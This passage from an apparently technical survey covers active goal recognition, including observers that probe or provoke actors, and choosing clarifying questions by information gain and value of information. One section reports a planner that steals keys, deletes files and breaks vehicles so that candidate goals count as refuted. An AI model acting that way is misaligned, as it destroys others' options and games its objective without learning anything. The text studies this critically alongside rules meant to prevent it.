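Gall and colleagues argue that wcd is a poor target for an observer under time pressure because it doesn't reflect improvements outside the worst case or the time left after recognition. Recognizing a goal at the third step is useless if the actor reaches it on that step, but may be early enough if the goal is ten steps away. They therefore prefer to minimize the expected fraction of the plan that the actor has completed when only one goal remains possible.

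To choose an intervention, the algorithm considers every intervention available now, every move the actor might make in response, every intervention after that, and so on until one goal is left. It averages the scores over the actor's possible moves, weighted by probability, and picks the option with the lowest score wherever the observer has a choice. The observer carries out the best first intervention, watches the actor's next move, updates its belief and searches again.

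The search also accounts for how long the observer takes to get into position. On the airport grid, a passenger has completed 39% of the walk on average when the goal becomes clear. A guard who blocks the first step up the column lowers this to 17%. If the guard can only close the column after the passenger has taken two steps up it, the average is 34%, because many passengers will have already turned by then.

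The experiments measured only running time, so they don't show how much earlier this observer recognizes goals. Gall and colleagues tested small grids with two to four goals and kept only the cases where an intervention could help. The running time grew exponentially with the length of the optimal plan to the second-furthest goal, and they tested lengths only up to five steps. They call the algorithm impractical for large domains and suggest approximate methods such as Monte Carlo tree search.

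### Provoking a reaction

While a barrier changes which routes are available, a provocation gives the actor something to respond to. Kabanza and colleagues proposed provocation in 2010 for opponents in real-time strategy games, and Bisson, Kabanza and colleagues tested a version of it in *Provoking Opponents to Facilitate the Recognition of their Intentions* (2011).

They model each possible behavior of the opponent as a set of states connected by events. In each state the opponent carries out some action, and an event makes it switch to another. For example, when a scout comes close, an opponent guarding a base might chase it, while one preparing an attack elsewhere might ignore it. The observer can cause this event by sending a scout.

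The observer simulates the opponent's possible reactions to each event it could cause and calculates the expected reduction in entropy, much as it would for a monitor on a map. It provokes the opponent if its current uncertainty and the expected reduction are both above set thresholds, and otherwise waits.

In 500 simulated scenarios, the opponent pursued two behaviors chosen from five that started very similarly. The provoking observer gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.946, compared with 0.762 for PHATT, an established passive recognizer. It also recognized the goal earlier, by about 20% of the plan. The two recognizers also represented plans differently, so provocation may not explain the whole difference.

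A provocation sometimes made a wrong hypothesis more probable, although later observations usually corrected this. The method considers only the opponent's immediate reaction, and Bisson and colleagues note that provoking an opponent can leave the observer vulnerable. The scripted opponents reacted as their scripts required, but a human opponent could fake a reaction. Bisson's master's thesis, *La reconnaissance de plan des adversaires* (2012), describes deception as one way adversaries resist recognition, but lists it among the topics for future work.

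### Cars that test other drivers

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, applied the idea to drivers who are not opponents. Their robot car tries to find out whether a nearby driver is attentive or distracted. This is a hidden state and not a goal, but the inference works the same way. The likelihood now depends on the observer's own action u as well as on the hidden state φ:

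b′(φ) ∝ b(φ) P(o | φ, u)

Here, o is the driver's response. The car predicts it with a model in which drivers choose actions according to their own preferences. Sadigh and colleagues learned these preferences from recorded driving, then gave collision avoidance less weight to model a distracted driver. The car plans its moves to maximize the expected fall in entropy plus a weighted score for ordinary safe driving.

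The researchers tested the car in three situations without programming its specific maneuvers. On a highway, the car nudged into the driver's lane or braked in front of the driver. At an intersection, it inched forward. Eight people aged 21 to 26 drove in a simulator, paying attention in some runs and playing a phone game in others. The car identified the drivers' state more accurately when it probed than when it only watched, for both attentive and distracted drivers.

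The car's average estimate of the probability that a driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. These figures combine the probing and passive versions, so they don't measure the benefit of probing. Eight drivers are enough to show that the method can work with people, but too few to show how reliable it would be on real roads.

### What a probe does to the person

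The most serious objection to such probing is that it burdens the person being tested. An attentive driver has to brake or swerve for a maneuver made partly to see how they react. A distracted driver reveals their state by failing to react, which brings the two cars closer together. In the simulator, the robot car reduced this risk by backing off from distracted drivers, but it had to create some risk first. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether people would accept being probed.

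A probe can also change what it is meant to measure. Sadigh and colleagues give the example of a defensive driver who becomes more aggressive after the car nudges them. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, raises a similar problem for a vehicle that asks its own driver to look at the road. The driver's glance may show that they understand the situation, or only that they followed the instruction. Feng treats it as an open problem to distinguish behavior that the prompt reveals from behavior that it causes.

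An observer that sets out to learn about someone can easily end up steering them. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulated a driver who wanted to travel at 25 m/s but was following a robot car moving at 20 m/s. After 50 seconds, an observer that only watched estimated the desired speed at 19.86 m/s, because the driver never had a chance to go faster. An observer that alternated between watching and probing estimated 23.56 m/s. The robot car then used this estimate to decide whether to slow down and block the driver so that they would move to the other lane.

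### When sabotage counts as recognition

Shvo and McIlraith tested what their planner would do if nothing stopped it from interfering. They gave the observer new actions that could make goals impossible to reach. The observer could change locks and steal keys on the grid, shut down servers and delete files in the intrusion domain, and break vehicles in logistics.

Without a rule against interference, the planner chose these actions whenever they gave it a plan that was certain to succeed. A test may come back negative and leave the list of goals unchanged, but stealing the only key to a room always works, because no plan for reaching the room is then possible and the goal counts as refuted. However, the observer has made the goal unachievable without finding out whether the actor was pursuing it.

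Shvo and McIlraith partly built this result in by specifying that the disruptive actions would satisfy the planner's objective, and they give no figures for how often it happened. Still, the experiment shows that "reduce the list of goals" is a bad objective if the observer can remove the goals themselves.

Their non-intervention condition rules this out by requiring that, for every candidate goal, all the plans that could achieve it remain possible while the observer carries out its own plan. This forbids stealing the key, but it also forbids the airport barrier, even though the barrier leaves both gates as close as before.

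| Rule | What must stay the same | Airport barrier | Stealing the only key |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing | Allowed | Allowed |
| Goal recognition design | The lowest cost of reaching each goal | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Non-intervention | Every plan for each goal | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Shvo and McIlraith call the condition strong and say that it may not always be desirable, since an obstacle can help reveal a goal. Their ban on actions that bring about or undo a landmark differs slightly from this condition. Closing one of two corridors removes some plans, but the ban may allow it because neither corridor is on every route, so closing one needn't affect a landmark. The ban can also forbid unlocking a door for the actor, even though this leaves every existing plan possible.

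### A probe the actor could accept

The cost rule is probably closer than non-intervention to what most people would accept, but it measures only the cost of the best plan. Moving the table in the living room might add no steps and still be a nuisance to someone carrying a tray or using a wheelchair. The rule also forbids a harmless one-step detour. A probe that someone could reasonably accept would keep their options open with little extra effort, be safe however they responded, and be easy to undo. Shvo and McIlraith suggest including the actor's frustration in the cost of the observer's actions, but they leave this to future work.

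If the actor is willing to help, the observer may not need to interfere. In *Action Selection for Transparent Planning* (MacNally, Lipovetzky and colleagues, 2018), the actor chooses actions that make its goal clear. In one example, a robot stacks lettered blocks to spell either "bash" or "habs". The most efficient first move for both words is to pick up the H. A robot spelling "bash" picks up the S instead, because that move is efficient only for "bash". In simulations, this method conveyed the goal faster than ordinary efficient planning. The actor may take longer to reach its goal, but it chooses the delay, and the observer doesn't have to block its path.

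## Which question reduces uncertainty about the goal the most?

An actor who is willing to help can answer questions, so the observer has to decide what to ask. One method is to treat each possible question as an experiment and choose the one with the highest expected information gain. The statistician Lindley introduced this measure in 1956, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, for experiments that aim to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision.

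### Two ways to calculate the gain

The observer has a belief b over the goals and is considering a question q. For every possible answer a, it needs P(a | g, q), the probability that a person with goal g would give that answer. If nobody can list the goals, a language model can help estimate these probabilities, as a later section describes. The overall probability of an answer is then

P(a | q) = Σ b(g) P(a | g, q)

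Once the observer hears the answer, Bayes' rule gives it a new belief b(g | a). The expected information gain (EIG) is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

EIG(q) = H(b) − Σ P(a | q) H(b | a)

This is how the earlier table scored positions for the monitor. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, also give a second form, which always produces the same number:

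EIG(q) = H(A | q) − Σ b(g) H(A | g, q)

Here A is the person's answer. The first term measures how uncertain the observer is about A before asking the question. The second measures how uncertain the observer would still be about A, on average, if it knew the person's goal.

The two forms agree because of Bayes' rule, which can be written as

b(g | a) / b(g) = P(a | g, q) / P(a | q)

If we take the logarithm of both sides and average over every combination of goal and answer, weighted by its probability, the left side becomes the first form and the right side becomes the second.

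The second form is often easier to use, because the observer doesn't have to work out a new belief for every answer. It also shows that a good question is one whose answer the observer can't predict now but could if it knew the goal.

*Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the hypotheses are two psychological theories. One is that people assume a coin is fair, and the other is that they estimate its bias from the flips they have seen. A researcher shows someone four flips and asks them to predict the fifth. After two heads and then two tails, both theories make the person equally likely to predict heads or tails. The entropy of the answer is therefore 1 bit, and it would still be 1 bit if the researcher knew which theory was true, so the answer doesn't help to distinguish them. After four heads, the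 chance of the person predicting heads is 1/2 under the first theory and 5/6 under the second, which gives an expected gain of 0.09 bits per person.

Ouyang and colleagues then tried all 16 sequences of four flips on 351 people. The expected gain had a correlation of at least 0.857 with how much the results actually changed the belief. Even experts can be poor judges of which question is most informative. When the same researchers scored 933 possible experiments on how people learn categories, a classic experiment that two psychologists had designed by hand ranked near the bottom third, and the best one had an expected gain 2.5 times as high.

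### An example with eight goals

Suppose an assistant is fetching a drink for its principal. The drink can be coffee or tea, hot or iced, and small or large. That makes eight goals, which the assistant considers equally likely, so its belief has an entropy of 3 bits.

| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the goal is known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you want tea?" | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
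| "Do you want a large iced tea?" | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 bits |
| "Do you want tea?" (10% of answers wrong) | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| "Did you sleep well?" | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |
| "Hot coffee, iced coffee, hot tea or iced tea?" | 2 | 0 | 2 bits |

The first question always leaves four drinks, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The second has a 1 in 8 chance of identifying the drink, but otherwise leaves seven drinks, or 2.81 bits. On average it leaves 2.46 bits, so its expected gain is 0.54 bits.

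In the third row, the room is loud and the assistant mishears one answer in ten. If it hears "yes", each of the four teas has a probability of 0.225 and each of the four coffees 0.025, which leaves 2.47 bits of uncertainty. A 10% error rate removes almost half of the information the question would provide, because the assistant can't tell which answers it misheard.

The answer to the fourth question is unpredictable but has nothing to do with the drink. The last question offers four options, so it gives twice as much information as any yes-or-no question could.

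The expected gain from a question is never negative, but a particular answer can leave the observer more uncertain. Suppose the principal wants the same drink 90% of the time and is equally likely to want any of seven others the rest of the time. The assistant's belief has an entropy of 0.75 bits. If it asks, "The usual?" and hears "no", the entropy rises to 2.81 bits. The answer is still useful because it stops the assistant from bringing the wrong drink.

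Ouyang and colleagues avoid this oddity by measuring how far the answer moves the belief with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. A "yes" moves the belief by 0.15 bits and a "no" by 3.32 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.47 bits, which equals the expected fall in entropy.

### How many questions it takes

A series of k yes-or-no answers can come out in at most 2^k ways. If two goals lead to the same series of answers, the observer can't tell them apart. To be sure of identifying one of n goals, it must allow for at least log₂ n questions, rounded up. Some goals may take fewer questions, but others then take more. Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*, point out that if the goals are equally likely, the average number of questions can't be below log₂ n either.

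Identifying one drink out of eight takes three questions, one goal out of a million takes 20, and one house out of the 10^400 in the house-building game takes about 1,329. At ten seconds per question, the principal would spend more than three and a half hours answering questions about the house.

These numbers halve if each question offers four options instead of two. Errors increase them. If each yes-or-no answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, it provides at most 0.53 bits. The observer then needs about 38 questions on average to become nearly certain which of a million goals is the right one, and about 2,500 for the houses.

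If the goals are not equally likely, the lower limit on the average number of yes-or-no questions is the entropy of the belief instead of log₂ n. This limit is much lower if most of the houses are implausible, but identifying a detailed goal can still take far more questions than anyone would want to answer.

So in a very large goal space, the assistant only needs to know enough to do the next part of the work well, not the whole goal. Rainforth and colleagues note that expected information gain can be defined for almost any quantity, so the assistant can apply it to one feature of the goal. If the walls of the house could have any of eight equally likely heights, three yes-or-no questions would identify the height, however many different houses share it. But a bit about the height counts the same as a bit about the color of the door, so the most informative question can still be the wrong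 one to ask, as the next section explains.

### Finding the best series of questions

A plan for asking questions forms a decision tree. The first question is at the root, and each answer leads to another question until only one goal is left. The best tree needs the fewest questions on average.

An assistant that always asks the most informative question next may not follow the best tree of questions. Suppose the principal wants a latte with probability 0.40 and each of four other drinks with probability 0.15. The assistant can choose any group of these drinks and ask whether the one the principal wants is in it.

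| First question | Expected information gain | Average number of questions in total |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it the latte or the mocha?" | 0.99 bits | 2.30 |
| "Is it the latte?" | 0.97 bits | 2.20 |

The second question splits the probability less evenly, but it identifies the drink 40% of the time. Otherwise it leaves four equally likely drinks, which take exactly two more questions to tell apart. The first question often leaves three equally likely drinks, which no yes-or-no question can split in half.

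The best tree is easy to find in this example because the assistant can ask about any group. Huffman coding, a standard data compression method, constructs it directly. In practice, the observer can only ask questions that make sense to people, and nobody can easily say whether the drink they want is in an arbitrary half of a long menu.

*Constructing Optimal Binary Decision Trees is NP-Complete* (Hyafil and Rivest, 1976) shows that finding the best tree is NP-hard when only certain questions are available, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The problem is hard because the value of the first question depends on how well the remaining questions can split each group of goals it might leave. Eight goals can form 256 different groups, 20 goals can form more than a million, and 100 goals can form more than 10^30.

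The same problem comes up when a doctor chooses tests or a mechanic looks for a fault. Garey and Graham (1974), in *Performance Bounds on the Splitting Algorithm for Binary Testing*, noted that the work required by exact methods grew exponentially. They analyzed a simpler rule that splits the remaining possibilities as evenly as it can at each step.

Even getting close to the best tree can be hard. *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting* (2013) shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an average number of questions below four times the minimum when all goals are equally likely. If the probabilities can differ, the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of goals, so no fixed multiple is achievable. These limits apply to the worst cases, and ordinary problems can be much easier.

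### Why one question at a time is usually good enough

A greedy observer asks the question that looks best now, updates its belief, and repeats. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified a condition under which this works well. Let Δ(q | ψ) be the expected benefit of asking q after the observer has received the answers ψ. The benefit is adaptive submodular if

Δ(q | ψ) ≥ Δ(q | ψ′)

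whenever ψ′ contains all the answers in ψ and possibly more. In other words, a question never becomes more valuable because the observer has asked other questions first. Golovin and Krause also require that no question has a negative expected benefit.

This helps when we compare the greedy observer with the best plan of k questions. Whatever the observer has learned so far, it could still match that plan by asking the plan's k questions. None of them will be worth more later than it is now, so at least one must now be worth at least 1/k of the remaining gap between the observer and the plan. The greedy choice is worth at least as much.

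Each greedy question therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap on average. After k questions, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. If the principal answers five questions, the greedy observer gets at least 63% of the expected benefit of the best five-question plan. If the principal answers ten, the greedy observer gets at least 86% of the expected benefit of that same five-question plan.

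Expected information gain doesn't meet this condition, because a question can become more informative after other answers. At the start, "Do you want a large iced tea?" provides 0.54 bits on average. Once the assistant knows that the principal wants iced tea, only the size is uncertain, and the same question provides 1 bit. Golovin and Krause instead measure the total probability of the goals that the answers rule out. By this measure, the question loses value. It rules out an average of 1.75 of the eight drinks at the start, but only one when two are left.

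The guarantee still covers an observer that maximizes information gain if the questions are yes-or-no and the answers are reliable, because both measures are then highest for the most even split. With more than two possible answers, the two measures can rank questions differently. For example, if there are 20 equally likely goals, one question might split them into groups of 10 and 10, and another into groups of 14, 3 and 3. The second question has a higher expected information gain (1.18 bits rather than 1), but it rules out fewer goals on average (9.3 rather than 10).

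Other guarantees limit how many questions a greedy observer needs to identify the goal completely. Golovin and Krause cite two for yes-or-no questions, from 1999 and 2004. Their own guarantee covers a wider range of problems, but Al-Thani and colleagues report that its original proof contained an error. Golovin and Krause replaced the guarantee with a weaker bound. *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (Harris and Nagarajan, 2024) gives a counterexample to the version of this bound that allows questions to have different costs. In the counterexample, the greedy method costs 15% more than the best plan, although the bound implies that it is optimal.

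*A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) gives the strongest general result. The observer asks the question that rules out the most goals on average per unit of cost. With m goals, its expected total cost is at most 8(1 + ln m) times the minimum, for any question costs, goal probabilities and number of possible answers. The paper also lists an earlier, tighter bound of ln m for yes-or-no questions and equally likely goals.

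With a million equally likely goals, ln m is about 14, so under these bounds the greedy observer could need about 14 times as many questions as the best tree, but it usually needs far fewer. In the latte example, it needed less than 5% more questions than the minimum, and Al-Thani and colleagues report that it performed very well on real identification problems. Most methods for the problem are still greedy in some way, according to *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (2026).

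### When the guarantee doesn't apply

Golovin and Krause's guarantee assumes that the observer starts with the right probabilities for the goals, but small errors do limited damage. If the observer picks questions with at least half the benefit of the best one available, the guaranteed minimum falls from 63% to 39% of the best plan's benefit.

The guarantee also assumes that each goal determines the answer to every question. If the observer sometimes mishears, it can ask again, but someone who has misunderstood the question will probably repeat the same wrong answer. Golovin and Krause call this persistent noise, and it requires a different measure of progress. The guarantee further assumes that asking a question doesn't change the goal, although a person may well think of something new when they hear the options.

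Diminishing returns can fail too. A traveler who doesn't know whether a nod means yes or no in the country they are visiting asks someone, "Are you going to the station?" and the person nods. Alone, this answer tells the traveler nothing about where the person is going, and neither does the answer to "Is the sky blue?" But the two answers together tell the traveler whether the person is going to the station.

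A greedy observer that counted only information about the destination would see no point in asking either question. Here, the observer can fix this by also counting information about what a nod means. There are then four equally likely combinations of destination and meaning, and each question removes 1 bit of uncertainty. Not every problem can be fixed so easily. Golovin and Krause prove that without diminishing returns, no efficient algorithm can come reasonably close to the best plan in every case, assuming that the polynomial hierarchy doesn't collapse (a standard assumption in complexity theory).

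### Asking students about their plans

*Sequential Plan Recognition* (Mirsky, Stern and colleagues, 2017) applied these ideas to VirtualLabs, a program in which students run simulated chemistry experiments. In one exercise, students have four substances, A, B, C and D, and must find out which react with each other. Most students mix them in pairs. Others pour all four into one flask and see what is left. A student who has just mixed A and B could be following either strategy.

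In this work, a hypothesis is a complete explanation of the student's actions so far. It can contain several plans, because students also explore and make mistakes. Each new action could continue an existing plan or start another one, so the number of hypotheses grows quickly. The recognizer PHATT produced an average of 19 hypotheses after three actions and 11,759 after seven, with more than 32,000 in some cases.

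Mirsky and colleagues ask students about a single plan, such as mixing all four substances in one flask. Many hypotheses share the same plan, so one answer can rule out many of them. Asking whether one particular hypothesis is correct would almost always produce a "no". If all 11,759 hypotheses were equally likely, the expected information gain would be about 0.001 bits. Asking students to describe their entire plan would take time and lead to errors.

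The plans are often incomplete, with some steps still undecided, and this complicates the interpretation of the answers. Suppose the observer asks about this plan:

- Plan 1: mix A with B, mix C with D at some point, and leave the rest open.

Another hypothesis contains a different plan:

- Plan 2: mix A with B, mix A with C at some point, and leave the rest open.

When the student says yes to plan 1, the observer can't discard plan 2, even though plan 2 isn't a more detailed version of plan 1. A student who intends to mix all the pairs would also say yes, and plan 2 could still develop into that student's complete plan. After a "yes", the observer therefore has to keep every hypothesis with a plan that could develop into the same complete plan as the one it asked about. It can discard the rest, such as a hypothesis that contains only the plan to mix all four substances at once.

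After a "no", the observer discards every hypothesis that contains the plan it asked about or a more detailed version of that plan. If the student isn't going to mix the substances in pairs, they can't be planning to mix them in pairs in a specific order. But a student who rejects one detailed version may still be following another, so the observer has to keep the vaguer plan. A "no" to a vague plan can therefore rule out many more hypotheses than a "no" to a detailed one.

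Mirsky and colleagues prove that these rules never discard a hypothesis that could still develop into the correct one. The proof assumes that the answers are truthful and that the recognizer's initial list contains every such hypothesis.

They compared four ways of choosing the next plan to ask about:

- Minimal entropy: the plan with the highest expected information gain.
- Most probable plan: the plan with the highest total probability across all hypotheses.
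- Most probable hypothesis: a plan from the hypothesis with the highest probability.
- Random: any plan.

The table shows the average number of questions asked in VirtualLabs before more questions could no longer narrow down the hypotheses. For comparison, it also shows log₂ of the average number of hypotheses, which is roughly the fewest questions needed if the hypotheses are equally likely and only one remains at the end.

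| | 3 actions | 4 actions | 5 actions | 6 actions | 7 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 19 | 83 | 363 | 2,011 | 11,759 |
| Log₂ of that number | 4.2 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Minimal entropy | 7.6 | 10.7 | 13.4 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| Most probable plan | 8.2 | 11.2 | 14.7 | 17.7 | 18.9 |
| Most probable hypothesis | 8.8 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| Random | 9.5 | 14.9 | 24.0 | 36.3 | 27.8 |

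The minimal entropy strategy needed the fewest questions throughout, but only slightly fewer than asking about the most probable plan. After seven actions, the difference was 0.6 questions, which was not statistically significant. Asking about the most probable plan works well when its probability is near one half. At 95%, the answer would almost certainly be "yes", and the observer would learn only 0.29 bits on average.

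Mirsky and colleagues gave more weight to the first five questions because people would not want to answer 18. Over those five, the minimal entropy method reduced the number of hypotheses significantly faster than every other method.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested the methods on 100 artificial problems with five goals each. After seven actions there were 25 hypotheses on average, but minimal entropy still took 18.4 questions and random choice took 28.7. About 30% of the hypotheses remained at the end with every method. They attribute this to ambiguity that no further question of this kind could resolve. A short list of hypotheses can therefore take as many questions as a long one if the available questions don't separate them well.

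No students answered questions in these experiments. The VirtualLabs data came from 35 recorded sessions, and experts had identified the correct hypothesis for each one. The results therefore measure how well the methods choose questions when every answer is correct. They don't show whether a student halfway through an experiment could say which plan they were following, or how much the interruption would disturb them. The longer journal version, *Sequential plan recognition* (2018), adds an analysis of computing time.

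## When is an answer worth the price of the question?

A mistake about which city the principal is flying to does far more harm than a mistake about their seat, but expected information gain doesn't reflect this difference. The value of information includes it by measuring how much an answer is expected to improve the assistant's next decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966) developed the idea in decision theory.

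Suppose the assistant will eventually take some action a, and U(g, a) is how good that action is for a principal with goal g. (In this section, a stands for an action and y for an answer.) Under the belief b, the expected utility of the action is

EU(a | b) = Σ b(g) U(g, a)

An assistant that doesn't ask should take the action with the highest expected utility. If it asks q and hears y, its belief becomes b_y, and it can choose again. The value of information is the expected improvement:

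VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) max_a EU(a | b_y) − max_a EU(a | b)

The sum runs over the possible answers. If a question has cost c, in the same units as utility, it is worth asking only if its value is greater than c. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a "clarify-or-commit" rule. At each turn, the assistant asks the question with the highest net value (value minus cost). When no question has a positive net value, it stops asking and acts.

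### Booking a flight to London

An assistant is 90% sure that its principal wants to fly to London, England, rather than London, Ontario. Booking the wrong city would cost the principal 100. The assistant has no idea whether the principal prefers a window or an aisle seat, but the wrong seat would cost only 2. Each question costs 3, and the answers are reliable.

| Question | Expected information gain | Expected loss if it guesses | Value of information | Value minus cost |
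|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which London?" | 0.47 bits | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 10 | 7 |
| "Window or aisle?" | 1 bit | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 1 | −2 |

The assistant should ask about the city and guess the seat. If it instead chose the most informative question, it would ask about the seat first.

These numbers can be rough. The city question is worth asking as long as the penalty for the wrong city is more than 30, and the seat question is worth asking only if the penalty for the wrong seat is more than 6.

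The value of a question also depends on what else the assistant can do. Suppose it can pay 2 extra for a ticket that the principal can switch to the other London for free. Its expected loss from not knowing which London is then 2, so asking saves 2 and is no longer worth its cost of 3.

An answer that can't change the action has no value, even if it is bad news. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give an example from a planning task in which a company that blends candy has some outdated prices in its records. The best possible profit is $2,800, but it would be $3,250 if the recorded price of glucose syrup were still correct. The same blend is best at either price, so asking about the syrup can't help, but asking about maltose can because its true price changes which blend is best.

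### Why free information doesn't hurt an ideal reasoner

If a question costs nothing, its value is never negative for an ideal reasoner whose options stay the same. Let a* be the best action before asking. The assistant can still take a* after any answer, so

max_a EU(a | b_y) ≥ EU(a* | b_y)

We then average both sides over the possible answers. The left side becomes the value of acting after the answer. The updated beliefs average out to the original belief, so the right side becomes EU(a* | b), the value of acting without asking. The value of acting after the answer is therefore at least as high, and it is higher if at least one possible answer would make some other action better than a*.

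Philosophers usually call this Good's theorem, after a 1967 note by I. J. Good. Skyrms (1990), in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that Savage had proved a version in 1954 and that Frank Ramsey had sketched one in the 1920s. Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds even if the answer only shifts the reasoner's probabilities without making anything certain, as long as the reasoner's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to have afterwards.

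Real questions can break the theorem's assumptions in several ways:

- **Asking can remove an option.** Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it works. For an assistant, the cheap fare may sell out while it waits for a reply. Timing matters for the same reason, since asking about the city is much less useful after the assistant has paid for the ticket. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats the decision to interrupt a task with a question as a special case of value of information.
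- **Knowing the answer can make an option worse.** Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography, who prefers the novel for its suspense. If they first find out who the villain is, they will enjoy the novel less, whoever the villain turns out to be. Similarly, asking someone which present they want spoils the surprise.
- **The reasoner may use the answer badly.** The proof assumes that it updates its belief by Bayes' rule and then takes the best action. An assistant that misunderstands the answer could do worse than if it hadn't asked.
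- **Other people may react.** In some games the player who moves first has an advantage, and Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, note that the second player can be worse off for seeing the first player's move. If the second player couldn't see it, the first player would have no move to exploit.

The theorem is also about averages under the reasoner's own belief. A particular answer may not help, and the belief itself may be unreasonable.

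### When one answer is not enough

The formula for VoI assumes that the assistant will act right after the next answer. This can make a useful question look worthless.

Suppose the principal is on a bad phone line, and the assistant mishears one answer in ten, independently each time. If it asks "Which London?" and hears "England", it will book England, as it would have done without asking. If it hears "Ontario", the two cities become equally likely, because the probability of a correctly heard "Ontario" (0.1 × 0.9) and the probability of a misheard "England" (0.9 × 0.1) are both 0.09. Booking England is still no worse than booking Ontario, so the answer has zero value even though it provides 0.21 bits of information on average.

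But the assistant could ask again after hearing "Ontario". If it hears "Ontario" a second time, the probability of Ontario rises to 0.9, and the assistant should change the booking.

| Plan | Expected loss from the wrong city | Expected cost of questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ask | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ask once | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Ask, and ask again after hearing "Ontario" | 2.8 | 3.54 | 6.34 |

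An assistant that looks only one question ahead would not ask at all, so its expected loss would be 10 instead of 6.34.

Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that value of information doesn't always have diminishing returns. They explain that it may take several observations to convince a decision-maker to change its action. The guarantee for greedy questioning in the previous section therefore doesn't apply here.

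The same problem can occur when every answer is reliable. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, gives an example with seven outcomes. Six form a ring, and the person likes two neighboring ones, which are worth about 0.95 each. The other four in the ring are worth about 0.05 each. The assistant doesn't know which pair the person likes. It can pick any neighboring pair and get one of the two outcomes at random, or it can pick the seventh outcome, which is worth about 0.75.

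With no questions, the best gamble is worth 0.35 on average, so the assistant should pick the safe outcome, which is worth 0.75. If it learns that the person likes outcome 1, the other outcome they like could be 2 or 6, and the best gamble is worth 0.725. If it learns that the person doesn't like outcome 1, the best gamble is worth 0.5. Neither answer changes the decision, and the same is true of a single question about any other outcome. However, two or three questions would identify the pair of outcomes the person likes and raise the expected utility to 0.95. With Boutilier's penalty of 0.02 per question, asking them would reduce utility by about 0.05 in total, compared with a gain of 0.20.

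Tang and colleagues found this effect in a more realistic problem, planning door-to-door rides with two vehicles. They used an optimization program to calculate how much knowing each missing fact matters. Their measure is the worst-case loss of the safest plan, on a scale where 1 is as bad as a plan that can't be carried out. A 25-minute limit on each ride scored 0 for a planner that knew only the company's records, but 0.141 for one that knew all the other missing facts. The score for an early return time for one vehicle instead fell from 0.353 to 0.007. So the value of a question can depend heavily on what the assistant already knows. The measure doesn't require probabilities, but it therefore counts an unlikely fact as much as a likely one.

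### The cost of looking further ahead

An assistant can avoid this mistake by including later questions in its calculation. Let V₀(b) be the expected utility of acting now. With up to k questions left, the best it can do is

Vₖ(b) = max{ V₀(b), max_q [ Σ P(y | q) Vₖ₋₁(b_y) − c ] }

The assistant either acts now or asks the best next question and continues optimally from there. Krause and Guestrin give a more general form that also lets observation costs differ.

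The amount of calculation grows quickly with the number of questions the system looks ahead. With five possible yes-or-no questions at each turn, looking one question ahead requires 10 updated beliefs, one for each possible answer to each question. Looking two ahead requires another 100, and the fifth level alone requires 100,000. If a language model estimates the beliefs, each one takes at least one call to the model.

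No method avoids this growth in general. Krause and Guestrin prove that just calculating the value of a given set of observations is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, even in a simple model where the observations are independent once the hidden state is known. They also show that no efficient algorithm can approximate the value to within any fixed factor unless P = NP. Efficient exact methods exist for some special cases, such as deciding when to read a single temperature sensor, where each reading depends directly only on the readings just before and after it.

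Boutilier's approach does most of the computation in advance. It models the problem as a POMDP in which the hidden state is the person's preferences, questions change only the assistant's belief, and a final decision ends the process. With four outcomes and six possible decisions, the main calculation took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. After that, choosing each question took hundredths of a second. However, the solution was approximate, and the program often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions.

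Another approach is to replace value of information with a measure that does have diminishing returns. *Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017) uses one called EC², which groups hypotheses by their best action and scores questions by how well they separate hypotheses in different groups. In Boutilier's example, each of the six possible pairs calls for a different gamble, so there are 15 combinations of two hypotheses to separate. Asking whether the person likes outcome 1 separates 8 of them, so the question scores well even though it can't change the decision yet. A greedy observer using EC² is guaranteed to find the best action at close to the minimum cost. But EC² doesn't measure how much better that action is, so it could still lead the assistant to ask about the seat.

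The assistant can also do a quick check without any search by calculating how much it would gain from learning the entire goal without asking anything. No series of questions can be worth more than that, so if the gain is less than the penalty for asking one question, the assistant can safely stop. In Boutilier's example, the gain is 0.20, ten times the penalty, so the assistant shouldn't stop just because each question on its own has a value of zero.

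### Acting, asking or doing nothing

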